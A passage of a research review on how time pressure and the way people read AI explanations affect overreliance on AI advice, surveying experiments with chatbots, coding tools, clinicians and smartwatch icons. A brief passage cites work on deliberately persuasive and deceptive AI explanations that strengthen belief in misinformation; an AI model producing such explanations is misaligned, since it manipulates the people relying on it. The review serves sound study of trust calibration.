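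In the second experiment, 228 people had 30 seconds per puzzle and 257 had no time limit. People consulted the chatbot on 49.9% of puzzles with the limit and 53.9% without it. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed it 72.3% of the time with the limit and 74.6% without it. Multiplying these rates suggests that, on puzzles where the chatbot's answer would be wrong, people adopted that answer roughly 36% of the time with the limit and 40% without it.

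Accuracy did fall, and it fell for everyone:

| Puzzles answered correctly | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| One puzzle with no chatbot available | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| People who used the chatbot once or never | 51.5% | 34.0% |
| People who used it more often, when it was right | 80.0% | 71.3% |
| People who used it more often, when it was wrong | 20.4% | 12.1% |

Hurried people who often used the chatbot still did far better with accurate advice than unhurried people did without it. But accurate advice didn't clearly reduce how much hurrying lowered accuracy. When Shaw and Nave pooled their experiments, time pressure lowered accuracy by 13.5 points both on puzzles where the chatbot was right and on puzzles where there was no chatbot.

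The researchers counted running out of time as a wrong answer, so someone who noticed the chatbot's mistake but was still working at 30 seconds got the same score as someone who copied it. The last row of the table is therefore not clear evidence of more surrender.

The claim that pressure increased surrender comes from the pooled analysis, which covers puzzles where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, and sorts them into three outcomes. The paper gives the shares of correct and failed rejections under time pressure and how much each changed. The other figures below are approximations calculated from those numbers.

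| What people did with wrong advice | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Followed it | about 76% | about 80% |
| Rejected it and got the puzzle right | about 18% | 6.2% |
| Rejected it and got the puzzle wrong | about 6% | 13.8% |

Shaw and Nave compared how often people followed wrong advice with how often they corrected it. Without a time limit, people followed it about four times for every time they corrected it (76 / 18). With a limit, they followed it about 13 times for every correction (80 / 6.2). The ratio therefore rose roughly threefold (3.19 in the paper's model, with a 95% interval from 1.03 to 9.88). Nearly all of the increase comes from the fall in successful corrections. Hurried people followed wrong advice only slightly more often in this analysis, but when they rejected it they were much less likely to find the right answer themselves.

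The 80% here doesn't match the 72.3% from the second experiment, perhaps because the two analyses treat unanswered puzzles differently. If the lower figure counts people who ran out of time as not having followed the advice, it could hide a small increase in following wrong advice. The experiment therefore provides no good evidence that time pressure makes people follow wrong advice more often, but it doesn't prove that time pressure has no effect.

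In this study, hurried people may have been less selective about which advice they followed. Without a time limit, participants followed right advice a little more often than wrong advice (80.3% compared with 74.6%). With a limit, they followed wrong advice more often (72.3% compared with 67.4%), though this reversal could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The wrong answers were the tempting ones, so hurried people may have found them easier to believe.

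The third experiment had 450 participants and no time limit. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and got immediate feedback on their answers. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for people without these rewards or feedback, and followed its right answers slightly more often. So they were better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious. Because the same people got both the rewards and the feedback, the experiment can't show which mattered. The feedback alone might have made people check, since it showed them that the chatbot made mistakes.

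### Too little time to change an answer

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, gave people either 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each luggage X-ray. Some worked alone, some had a highly reliable aid and some had a less reliable one. In one experiment, the aid gave its advice before people inspected the X-ray, and having less time worsened results with or without an aid. In a second experiment, the advice came after the inspection, and having less time worsened results only for people who worked alone.

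Rosbach and colleagues cite this research as a case in which people relied less on automation under pressure. The performance results, at least, fit poorly with those of Rice and colleagues. If hurried people had simply deferred to a highly reliable aid, their results should have risen towards the aid's. Time pressure did not improve results in either experiment, and people with an aid mostly did worse than the aid would have done alone. The second experiment is harder to interpret because people may have relied more on the aid as their own inspection got worse, by just enough to cancel out the harm.

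*How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (Cao, Gomez and Huang, 2023) reports the clearest case of hurry reducing reliance on AI. Participants first studied the problem, then saw the AI's suggestion and made a final decision. The researchers limited the time for each phase separately. People with more time for the final decision were more likely to follow the AI, while the effect of more time to study the problem depended on the task.

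This makes sense if people keep their first answer unless they find a reason to change it. In the study, participants generally did keep their first answers. To switch, they would have to take in the AI's suggestion, compare it with their own reasoning and decide that the AI was more likely to be right. If time runs out first, they keep the answer they have. Time pressure would then stop them from following some wrong advice, but also some right advice.

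### Handing work over to a coding tool

In programming, people ask an AI to do part of the work, so a simple count of accepted answers misses much of what they hand over. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, tried to measure this. They recorded 40 freelance developers building small web applications with any AI tools they liked. Half had one hour and half had four. A language model, GPT-5.2, then estimated which steps each developer would have needed without AI. The score is the share of steps saved:

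(steps without AI − steps taken) / steps without AI

A developer who took 12 steps where the model estimated 20 would score (20 − 12) / 20, or 0.4. The average score was 0.451 with the one-hour limit and 0.308 with the four-hour limit (p = 0.018). Developers with one hour used the AI's output unchanged in 25.6% of their interactions with it, compared with 11.9% for those with four hours, and rejected it less often.

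This is weaker evidence about time pressure than it appears, because the researchers assumed that hurry increases reliance and ran the experiment to check whether their score would detect it. They call the existing evidence for that assumption robust, but the studies they cite for it don't include Rieger and Manzey or Cao and colleagues. The share of steps that involved AI differed significantly between the groups, at 16.4% with one hour and 9.7% with four, but several other measures, such as the share of code that came from the AI, did not.

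The score also doesn't measure overreliance. A developer who asks an AI for working code and gets it saves steps and may lose nothing. The researchers therefore asked everyone ten questions about how their program worked. People who had handed more over to the AI remembered slightly less, but with a group of 40, a correlation this weak (−0.145) could easily be chance. It strengthened to −0.44 only when the researchers left out 11 people who had handed over a lot and still understood their programs. Some of those 11 had used the AI to learn how to build features they couldn't have built alone.

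### What could reconcile the results?

The experiments differ in when people received advice and whether it came with an explanation, as well as in what happened under pressure.

| Study | When people got advice | Explanation | With less time, people... |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rice and colleagues | Before deciding | None described | depended on the aid more |
| Rastogi and colleagues | Before deciding | None | followed more planted mistakes |
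| Greinecker | Before deciding | None, confidence, highlights or both | complied more |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Two weeks after a first estimate | Example images and cell markings | moved more, but overturned no more correct judgements |
| Shaw and Nave | When they asked | Short rationale | followed wrong advice about as often, but corrected it less |
| Rieger and Manzey | Before or after inspecting | None described | did worse if advice came first, but not if it came afterwards |
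| Cao and colleagues | After a first answer | None described | switched to the AI less (when revising time was short) |
| Padmakumar and colleagues | When they asked | Whatever their tools provided | handed over more work |

The studies may disagree partly because people were left with different answers when time ran out. If the AI's advice is already on the screen and people have no answer of their own, accepting the advice is quickest, but if they have already answered, it is quickest to keep that answer. This explanation fits the results from Rastogi and colleagues, Greinecker, and Cao and colleagues. It also fits the results from the pathologists. They had given a first estimate, but after the two-week gap few would have remembered it for each of 20 images, so in practice the AI's figure was the one in front of them.

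Rieger and Manzey's results are the main difficulty for this account. When the aid's advice came first, accepting it should have been the quick option, yet people still did worse under time pressure. Also, only Cao and colleagues set separate time limits for the two phases. Swaroop and colleagues, who didn't, note that their answer-first result probably depends on how rushed people were in each phase.

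The time it takes to get the advice could also matter. In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people had to put the puzzle to a chatbot and read its reply, which takes up a large part of a 30-second limit. They consulted it slightly less often under pressure, though the paper reports no test of that difference. Asking for help is more worthwhile when the AI does work that would otherwise take much longer. The developers with an hour could save a good part of it with one request. *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support System for Strike Planning* (Boussemart and colleagues, 2009) found that people in a simulated military planning task called on the automation more often when time was short, without clearly changing their strategy. This idea could explain who asks for advice, but it does little to explain whether people follow wrong advice once they have it.

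Expertise doesn't explain the conflict very well. Among the pathologists, each step up a four-step scale of experience lowered the reliance index by 0.06, about as much as the countdown raised it. But as a group, the pathologists still relied on the AI more under time pressure, as did the online workers in Rastogi and colleagues' experiment. Knowledge may matter more for what people can do with extra time, since someone who can't recognise a mistake in ten seconds may not recognise it in 25 either.

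Scoring accounts for more of the disagreement than any of these, because different scoring methods give different answers within a single experiment. A pathologist who moves from 60% to 80% after seeing the AI's 90% adds a lot to the reliance index, but doesn't change the count of overturned judgements because both estimates are above the 25% threshold. One who moves from 24% to 26% barely affects the average index but may add to the count. Time pressure can therefore raise the index without changing the count. Similarly, in Shaw and Nave's data, the rate at which people followed wrong advice hardly changed, while the ratio of following to correcting tripled.

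Also, not all the studies with the clearest increases measured overreliance. Rice and colleagues measured dependence on the aid, Greinecker measured compliance with both right and wrong suggestions, and Padmakumar and colleagues measured saved effort. In the studies compared here, only Rastogi and colleagues found that people followed a larger share of wrong advice when they had less time. They tested this on eight planted cases, with an AI that participants believed was 85% accurate.

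Differences in whether people saw an explanation don't account for the disagreement either, since reliance rose in studies with and without one. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, some combinations of pressure and explanation improved people's use of advice, while others made it worse.

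## How does shallow understanding lead to overtrust?

A pharmacist who skims or misreads an AI tool's explanation learns little about whether its advice is right, so she has no reason to trust the tool more and could just as easily trust it less. There are three main ideas about why her trust might rise anyway. She may assume the tool is competent because it gives reasons. She may find the reasons persuasive even when they are wrong or incomplete. Or she may feel that she has checked the advice just by reading the reasons. More than one of these could happen at once, and most experiments can't fully separate them.

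### Reasons as a sign of competence

In a 1978 study by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a researcher asked 120 people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed when given no reason, and 94% agreed when the researcher claimed to be in a rush. Nearly as many, 93%, agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier.

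Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, looked for the same effect in software. They asked 30 people with an IT background to use a mock-up diet app to plan meals for their mother, who, in the scenario, wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch.

Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw "placebic" explanations, which were phrased as reasons but were meant to contain no information, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The other ten learned how the app would calculate calories and nutritional values, and how certain each recommendation was.

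| Out of ten people | No explanation | Placebic explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Agreed that they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

More people felt they understood with placebic explanations than with real ones, although four people with real explanations strongly agreed that they understood and nobody with placebic ones did. These numbers are small, and Eiband and colleagues did not test them for statistical significance. If explanations made no difference to the choice of salad, a gap as wide as four to none would still occur about 9% of the time.

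The placebic explanations also had some content. At mealtimes, the app told that group that the recommended meal would give them the best result because the algorithm had calculated it. The four who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise. The study can't show that anyone trusted the app too much, because the app had no working algorithm. But an explanation that raises trust without giving any evidence of a tool's quality should raise it for a bad tool as well as a good one.

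People can also be impressed by an explanation they know they don't understand. *Explainability pitfalls* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) discusses an earlier study by Ehsan and colleagues in which participants imagined they were trapped explorers who depended on three robots. They watched videos of the robots crossing a field of boulders and lava to fetch food. All three made the same moves, but one gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced its actions, and one displayed unlabelled numbers.

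Participants didn't know that the numbers were Q-values, which are a robot's estimates of how good each available action is. If "left" had a value of 4.1 and "right" 3.8, even someone who knew this could tell only that the robot preferred left, not why.

People with and without a background in AI both put unwarranted faith in a robot's numerical explanations. Those with a background associated mathematics with logical thinking, and one wrote that it had "an aura of intelligence". They rated this robot the least understandable but also more intelligent, and many thought they could act on the numbers later. People without a background thought the robot must be clever because they couldn't understand its numbers.

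Because the robots behaved identically, the difference in how intelligent they seemed must have come from how they presented their actions. The researchers had included the numbers only as a baseline and didn't expect them to increase trust. Ehsan and Riedl call such unintended harms "explainability pitfalls", to distinguish them from "dark patterns", designs that deliberately trick people. However, participants only gave their impressions of videos and never had to accept or reject advice. Their faith in the numbers also didn't depend on an illusion of explanatory depth, since they knew they hadn't understood them.

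Explanations can also reduce trust. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir et al., 2019) found, in an image-classification experiment, that people underestimated a system's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. Perhaps people can tell when the explanation of a picture is poor because they can see the picture themselves. If a system labels a photograph "dog" and highlights the sky, anyone can see that something is wrong, but few people could say whether a Q-value is sensible.

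People may also treat an explanation's length as a sign of competence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely it was that a language model had answered a question correctly. The researchers expected most participants to find the questions too hard to answer themselves and therefore to rely on the model's explanation. One experiment, with 122 people, used the models' usual explanations. The other, with 179, varied the explanations' length and how certain they sounded.

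People overestimated the models' accuracy when they saw the normal explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. This study comes closer to measuring overtrust than most do, because it compares what people believe about an answer with how often such answers are right.

The overestimate may be partly due to the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions that covered a wide range of model certainty, and the three models answered only 50%, 55% and 63% of them correctly. Anyone who expected a model to match its usual accuracy would have overestimated it on these questions, regardless of the explanation. This doesn't affect the finding about length, since people judged short and long explanations of the same kind of question.

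### Explanations that persuade

A reader who takes in an explanation's content may still find it convincing when the AI's advice is wrong. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested explanations on tasks where people and the AI were about equally good, so each had a chance of catching the other's mistakes. In most earlier experiments, the AI was far better than people, and people working with it did worse than the AI alone.

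Online workers judged whether 50 reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, with help from an AI that was right about 84% of them. Others answered 20 questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was right about 65% of them. Some people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation. Each condition had around 100 people. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words or sentences that supported the AI's answer. For the law-school questions, it was a short argument that one of the researchers had written or adapted from a test-preparation book.

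On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time working alone, 89% with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when highlights were added. Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy on the other two tasks either.

An unchanged average can hide a change in how people respond to mistakes. In a pilot with beer reviews, highlights slightly improved people's accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, and the researchers saw a similar pattern in the main study. Suppose that highlights make people two percentage points more likely to accept right answers and ten points more likely to accept wrong ones. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, the effects on accuracy almost cancel out:

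0.84 × 2 − 0.16 × 10 = +0.08 points

A study that measured only overall accuracy would find nothing, although people were accepting many more of the AI's mistakes.

The AI wrongly judged one of the book reviews positive and highlighted its most favourable sentence. The researchers point out that a reader could easily stop there and miss the negative ending. That reader would have fully understood the explanation but read the review superficially because of it. In the pilot, highlighting the evidence for both answers made people less likely to accept the AI's mistakes, but it also lowered their overall accuracy compared with highlighting only one side.

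In *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026) measured partial agreement by using ratings instead of yes-or-no decisions. They gave 218 people the CVs of six job applicants and an AI's suitability score for each. The score was accurate for three applicants and 40% too low for the other three. Half of the participants also saw explanations of the scores.

The researchers hoped that explanations would help people notice when a score didn't fit the CV. Participants departed further from inaccurate scores than from accurate ones, but those given explanations departed less from the inaccurate scores than those without them. Explanations had little effect when the score was accurate.

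The result is consistent with the explanations persuading people only when the score was wrong, but also with a general increase in trust. Someone who reads the CV carefully will give a rating close to an accurate score anyway, so an explanation can hardly move them closer to it. An inaccurate score leaves much more room for an explanation to change the rating.

Before running their experiment, Marusich and colleagues expected that more persuasive explanations from GPT-4o would increase reliance and lower accuracy, but neither happened. Reliance clearly rose only with the neutral explanations, and much of that rise was on wrong predictions. The increase fell just short of statistical significance with mildly persuasive explanations and seemed to taper off with extremely persuasive ones. Accuracy was about the same in all the groups, although participants learned after every answer whether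 they had been right.

So plainly worded explanations had at least as much effect as persuasive ones. People may have noticed and discounted the exaggerated, manipulative language in the most persuasive version. Of the 80 people in each condition, 24 did better than the AI when they saw predictions alone, 25 with neutral explanations, 18 with mildly persuasive ones and 19 with extremely persuasive ones. These differences could be due to chance.

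In that experiment, GPT-4o was defending its own predictions. Explanations designed to mislead may have a stronger effect. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive explanations can also strengthen belief in misinformation.

### Believing one has checked

Someone who overestimates their understanding of an explanation may think they have verified the AI's advice when they have only followed the argument for it. One sign of this would be that people stop asking questions once they have an explanation.

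Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found such a sign in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional chatbot called Theta. Its answer was either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without links to sources. The explanations gave details supporting the answer, as chatbots usually do, rather than an account of how the model had reached it.

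Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. People who saw an explanation, sources or both were also more confident in their final answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. This is reasonable if the extra material has settled the matter, but a follow-up question might have exposed a wrong answer.

If feeling that they have checked a recommendation leads people to overtrust it, making explanations easier to understand won't necessarily help. Naiseh and colleagues' study of 41 medical practitioners, *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, tests this. Each practitioner screened ten prescriptions for invented patients. Two came with no explanation, and two with each of four kinds of explanation (global, local, example-based and counterfactual). In each pair, one recommendation was right and the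 other wrong.

After each case, practitioners rated their agreement with statements about the tool on a scale of one to five. Naiseh reports these ratings in the thesis, along with how often practitioners agreed with the AI and how often they decided correctly. The rates of agreement with right and wrong advice in this table follow from the last two figures, because half of the recommendations of each kind were right.

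| Explanation | Understandability rating | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | about 60% | about 40% |
| Global | 2.15 | 93% | 49% |
| Local | 2.36 | 90% | 49% |
| Example-based | 3.38 | 90% | 46% |
| Counterfactual | 3.65 | 93% | 46% |

Practitioners found the example-based and counterfactual explanations much more understandable than the other two kinds, but were hardly any better at rejecting wrong advice with them. Of the 41 practitioners, 19 followed the wrong recommendation with each of these two kinds, and 20 did with each of the others. None of the four kinds significantly changed how often people followed wrong advice.

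The rating isn't a good measure of understanding, because the statement was "I will use the AI because I can understand how the system behaves". A doctor who understood the tool and didn't want to use it would have to disagree with it. The study also had no comprehension test, so it can't show whether people who really understood an explanation would have caught more mistakes.

Practitioners also rated the AI's technical competence higher when they saw counterfactual explanations (3.46) than when they saw other types (2.81 to 3.00). One participant, P12, could see how the AI reasoned about the case and concluded that it was reasonable. But reasoning can be easy to follow and still be wrong, and a patient could be harmed if, for example, a counterfactual is based on a blood result that the model has misread.

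Practitioners agreed with the AI in about 70% of cases when they had an explanation and in 50% when they didn't. Naiseh interprets this increase as a sign of overreliance, but in this study explanations seem mainly to have reduced under-reliance. Most of the increase came from correct advice, which people rejected about 40% of the time when they had no explanation. Agreement with wrong advice rose much less, and that rise could be due to chance. Explanations also raised the share of correct decisions from 60% to between 71% and 73%.

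Another experiment found that the people most satisfied with explanations did worst. Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024), in *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, gave 136 people questions about short texts, along with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Some people saw texts in which other people or software had highlighted the parts that mattered to the answer. Others saw a written explanation or none.

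Participants who trusted the AI more, and were happier with its explanations, generally scored lower. One type of software-generated highlighting got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, but the people who saw it had the highest average score. However, the differences in score between explanation types were not statistically significant.

Pafla and colleagues suggest that people check whether the highlighted words match their own idea of what is relevant, a tendency they call explanation confirmation bias. For example, an AI asked when a bridge opened might answer with the year construction began and highlight the sentence containing both dates. The reader sees that this is the right sentence and accepts the answer without checking whether the year is correct.

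The correlation is weaker evidence than it may appear. When an AI is wrong half the time, people who trust it more will tend to score lower, whatever they think of its explanations. People who find the task hard may also be more grateful for help. None of these studies asked people whether they thought they had checked the answer, which would be the most direct evidence. Kim and colleagues recorded whether participants clicked on sources, and a similar experiment could compare clicks with what participants say they verified.

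### When explanations make people more doubtful

Misunderstanding an explanation can also lower trust. The pharmacist who thought a high weight for blood tests meant the tool was biased would have had less reason to follow it even when it was right. In the interviews from Naiseh's study of 41 practitioners, some people who rated local and global explanations low said they needed help interpreting them. When participants in Spillner and colleagues' study were wrong and the AI was right, they kept their own answer about half the time, so undertrust isn't rare.

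Too much information may have the same effect. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) examines software agents that act on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations of the agent's behaviour reduced trust compared with no explanation, although the agent was trustworthy. Contrastive explanations, which covered only why the agent did one thing instead of another, produced more trust than full ones. The researchers suspect that the full explanations were too long or complicated. They also cite a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because the explanations contained information people already had.

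This seems to conflict with Steyvers and colleagues' finding that longer explanations raised confidence. The results may differ because of how much effort the extra length demands of readers, though neither study tested this. A longer answer to a trivia question is still easy to read and may look more thorough, while a full account of an agent's beliefs and goals is hard to follow.

Some explanations do help people reject wrong advice, as highlighted routes did for hard mazes in Vasconcelos and colleagues' study. Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on a chatbot's wrong answers when its explanation contradicted itself than when the explanation was consistent or absent. Sources also reduced reliance on wrong answers. They increased reliance on right answers too, though less than explanations did.

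The result for contradictions needs some caution because the researchers relied on contradictions that happened to appear in explanations written by real chatbots. Chatbots may contradict themselves more often on certain questions, and people may also be more suspicious of the answers to those questions for other reasons. A contradiction also helps only people who read both conflicting statements, so it probably offers little protection to those who skim.

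Steyvers and colleagues began explanations with wording that expressed low, medium or high certainty. When this wording matched the model's certainty, measured by the probability it assigned to its answer, people estimated the model's accuracy better and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. A reader could get this benefit without understanding the rest of the explanation.

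### From hurry to overtrust

None of these experiments measured hurry, comprehension and overtrust together. Even combined with the findings about time pressure, they don't establish that hurried people trust the AI too much because they read its explanations badly and misunderstand them. The evidence for each step comes from different people doing different tasks.

The evidence is weakest for the claim that hurrying leads to misunderstanding. In Chromik and colleagues' loan study, the group that spent less time on the explanations made worse predictions, but nobody had made them hurry. Xuan and colleagues' results for the bar chart suggest that extra time may not help readers who don't realise there is more to understand.

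There is also little direct evidence that misunderstanding leads to overtrust. Chromik et al. and Xuan et al. tested comprehension but didn't ask people to accept or reject advice, while Naiseh et al. and Kim et al. asked for those decisions but didn't test comprehension. The experiments on placebic explanations and Q-values show that people can be impressed by an explanation that tells them almost nothing, but they don't show that people would have been less impressed if they had understood it better.

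Researchers have tested more directly whether hurry increases overreliance, and their results conflict. In the clearest case, Swaroop and colleagues found that overreliance rose under time pressure in the group that received the AI's advice first. This doesn't show that misunderstanding caused the rise, because participants may have skipped the explanations to save time rather than misunderstood them.

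Padmakumar and colleagues' study of developers comes closest to covering the whole sequence. But its questions were about the developers' own programs, not an explanation of advice, and handing work to an AI is not the same as overtrusting it.

Hurry might even weaken some effects of an explanation, because someone who skips an argument can't be persuaded by it. But they can still notice that the tool has provided a long paragraph or an impressive set of numbers. If hurried people respond mainly to the presence of reasons, then a placebic explanation should influence them about as much as a real one. With more time, the content should start to matter. Eiband and colleagues recommend placebic explanations as a comparison in future experiments, and adding a time limit would test this prediction.

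An experiment on the whole sequence would also have to estimate how much of the extra overreliance comes from misunderstanding. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a time limit lowers people's scores on a comprehension test by 20 percentage points, and that each ten-point drop in comprehension raises overreliance by three points. Misunderstanding would then add six points to overreliance:

(20 / 10) × 3 = 6

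If overreliance rose by 18 points in total, the other 12 points must have had another cause, such as people skipping the check. Researchers can't reliably combine the 20 from one study with the three from another, because both figures depend on the task, the explanation and the people.

Even if a study measured everything in the same people, a link between understanding and overreliance wouldn't show that one affects the other, because careful people probably understand explanations better and also follow less wrong advice. To test whether understanding matters, researchers would have to vary it separately from time pressure. They could teach half of the participants what an explanation leaves out, as the chatbot in *Explanation Navigator* did, and then give everyone a mixture of right and wrong advice, with or without a time limit. They would also need to ask how often participants think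 the AI is right, since overreliance alone doesn't prove overtrust. If hurry increased overreliance just as much among people who had learned the explanation's limits as among those who hadn't, misunderstanding those limits would be an unlikely cause of the increase.

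## Can explanations be made to be understood quickly?

Designers can help people who hurry past explanations by slowing them down or by making explanations quicker to understand. A quick explanation has to save time and still help people tell good advice from bad, but so far researchers have mostly tested whether it saves time.

### Four icons on a watch

Wang, Iuzzolino and colleagues (2025), in *Less or More*, tested explanations small enough for a smartwatch. Their 44 participants watched 30-second videos of everyday activities such as cooking, filmed with a head-mounted camera, and imagined being the person wearing it. After each video, a simulated watch on the computer screen suggested something to do next on a device, such as searching for a cooking video. The participant then accepted or dismissed the suggestion.

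Each participant judged ten suggestions in each of four conditions. The first had no explanation. In the second, the watch displayed a scrollable paragraph. In the third, it instead displayed four icons with short labels, showing what the AI had inferred about the person's location, activity, goal and object in use. The fourth had the same icons, but they appeared automatically only when the AI's confidence was low. Otherwise, participants had to press a button to see them.

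| Change compared with no explanation | Paragraph | Icons | Icons, sometimes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to decide (apparently in seconds) | +4.6 | +1.9 | +2.7 |
| Suggestions accepted | about the same | +6.8 points | about the same |
| Self-rated understanding of the AI (1 to 7) | +1.1 | +1.0 | +0.8 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | +0.4 | +0.5 | no clear change |

The icons added less than half as much time as the paragraph did. Participants also rated the mental effort of reading the icons about 0.8 points lower on a seven-point scale, but deciding whether to accept a suggestion took about as much effort as before.

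Participants felt they understood the AI about equally well with icons and with the paragraph. One statement they rated was that they could predict the AI's behavior, but nobody asked them to make a prediction. In interviews, 23 of them said the icons, or the logic connecting them, were hard to understand.

The study included doubtful suggestions but did not test how people handled them. The AI had low confidence in five of the ten suggestions in each set, and three raters who judged a sample also thought the low-confidence ones much less likely to be correct. But Wang and colleagues report acceptance only for good and doubtful suggestions combined. If the whole 6.8-point rise came from the doubtful half, people accepted about 13.5 points more of those. It is equally possible that the whole rise came from the good half. The researchers warn that the gain in trust may be "superficial trust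 based on simplicity rather than understanding".

### Reading a face in a thirtieth of a second

In *SketchXplain*, Zhang, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) set much tighter time limits. Their AI identifies facial expressions in photographs, and their program explains each result with a simple line drawing. Saliency maps, the more common explanation for such models, cover the important parts of the picture with coloured blobs. A blob over the mouth shows that the model used that area, but not whether the mouth was smiling or pouting.

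The model first looks for facial movements, such as raised inner eyebrows, and predicts the expression from them. The program finds lines in the parts of the photograph that mattered most, then adjusts 24 pen strokes to raise a score that is roughly:

similarity to the photograph + 0.1 × similarity to the predicted expression − 0.01 × curviness

In the timed experiment, 176 online participants each saw 72 pictures for between 33 and 167 milliseconds, with random lines flashing before and after each one. The pictures were sketches, saliency maps, plain outlines, drawings from an earlier sketching program, or the photographs themselves. Participants chose which of six expressions each picture conveyed and selected up to three facial movements they had seen. A pilot study with exposures of up to 500 milliseconds had found no significant differences beyond 167 milliseconds.

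When the images were shown for 33 milliseconds, people named the AI's answer more often from the sketch or the outline than from the full photograph, perhaps because the photograph contained too much detail. With longer exposures, they named it most often from the photograph. People recalled more facial movements from the sketches than from any other explanation, except at the shortest exposure. Saliency maps on their own were the least helpful.

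These results show that people can take in a sketch very quickly, but not that the sketch helps them judge the AI. Zhang and colleagues counted an answer as correct when it matched the AI's label, so anyone who noticed that the label was wrong would have lost a point. The program also alters each drawing to look more like the predicted expression. If the model mistakes a grimace for a smile, the sketch may make the face look happier than it is, and the viewer will take in that mistake within a thirtieth of a second.

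The researchers did not measure whether people could spot the AI's errors, though they say that spotting errors is especially important for reducing overreliance. They also did not ask how complex or satisfying people found the sketches. They expect the differences between pictures to shrink when people have time to think.

The speed probably depends on how well people already know faces. The team also drew sketches over photographs of skin lesions, to help people without medical training look for signs of melanoma. They didn't run a timed test of the lesion sketches because people would have needed substantial training first. Ten people tried them without a time limit, and one said the lines took longer to understand than a plain outline.

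### Checking an answer and solving the problem

People can understand an explanation instantly and still be unable to tell whether the AI's advice is right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the advice. To do that, the explanation has to take less effort to check than the task takes to solve.

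Suppose someone asks where Albert Einstein was born, and the AI answers "Ulm" and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can confirm the answer at a glance. Now suppose the AI says that a film review is positive and highlights the opening lines, which praise the special effects. The review later calls the film terrible. The highlighted lines are just as quick to read, but to check the AI's answer, the reader has to finish the review, which was the original task.

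The saving is easy to estimate for someone who checks first and solves the task only when the check fails. Their average time is:

checking time + (share of advice that is wrong × solving time)

Suppose reading the whole text takes 60 seconds, reading the highlights takes 5, and the AI is right 80% of the time. The birthplace question then takes an average of 5 + (0.2 × 60) = 17 seconds. The review takes 65 seconds, because the highlights aren't enough to check the AI's answer and the reader still has to read the whole text. To save time, checking also has to be much faster than solving. If checking took 50 seconds, the average would be 62 seconds, so ignoring the AI would be faster.

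Some explanations let people check only part of an AI's answer. A line through a maze proves that an exit is reachable, but Fok and Weld expect it would not help people who need the exit with the shortest route, unless the AI also drew the routes to the other exits. The explanations in the alien clinic also could show that a medicine worked, but not that it was the best one.

The four icons on the watch let the wearer see at once if the AI has mistaken a kitchen for an office. But even if all the icons are right, the wearer may not want a cooking video.

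Fok and Weld compared 29 results from earlier experiments to see when a person and an AI working together did better than either alone. The teams did so in all five results with verifiable explanations, but in only three of the other 24, and in those three they also did so without explanations. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations were verifiable after the results were known. The five tasks, which included mazes and trivia questions, also had answers that someone could prove right or wrong. Even with a good explanation, a loan officer can't check in advance whether an applicant will repay.

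### What clinicians asked for

Naiseh and colleagues asked clinicians how they would redesign the explanations in the prescription tool. Eight practitioners, in two online sessions of four, discussed the tool, sketched their own versions and criticised one another's ideas. Many of their suggestions would make explanations quicker to use:

- **Levels of detail.** One participant put a short summary at the top, with the full local and counterfactual explanations underneath for anyone who wanted them.
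- **Grouping.** Six participants combined related factors, for example by giving a patient's whole smoking history one value.
- **Ordering.** Some wanted to see first what they normally look at first, such as age and smoking habits. Two would have hidden any factor with less than 15% influence.
- **Visual cues.** They used green, yellow and red for high, moderate and low confidence, and arrows to show which way a value would have to change.

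The sessions did not test whether following any of these preferences improves decisions. Some could hide what a clinician needs to know. If years of smoking move the tool 12 points towards "reject" and having quit moves it back 10, grouping the two gives a value of 2, which makes smoking look unimportant. A 15% cut-off could remove several small factors that matter together. Naiseh and colleagues also note that a clinician who can choose what to see may end up with a biased view.

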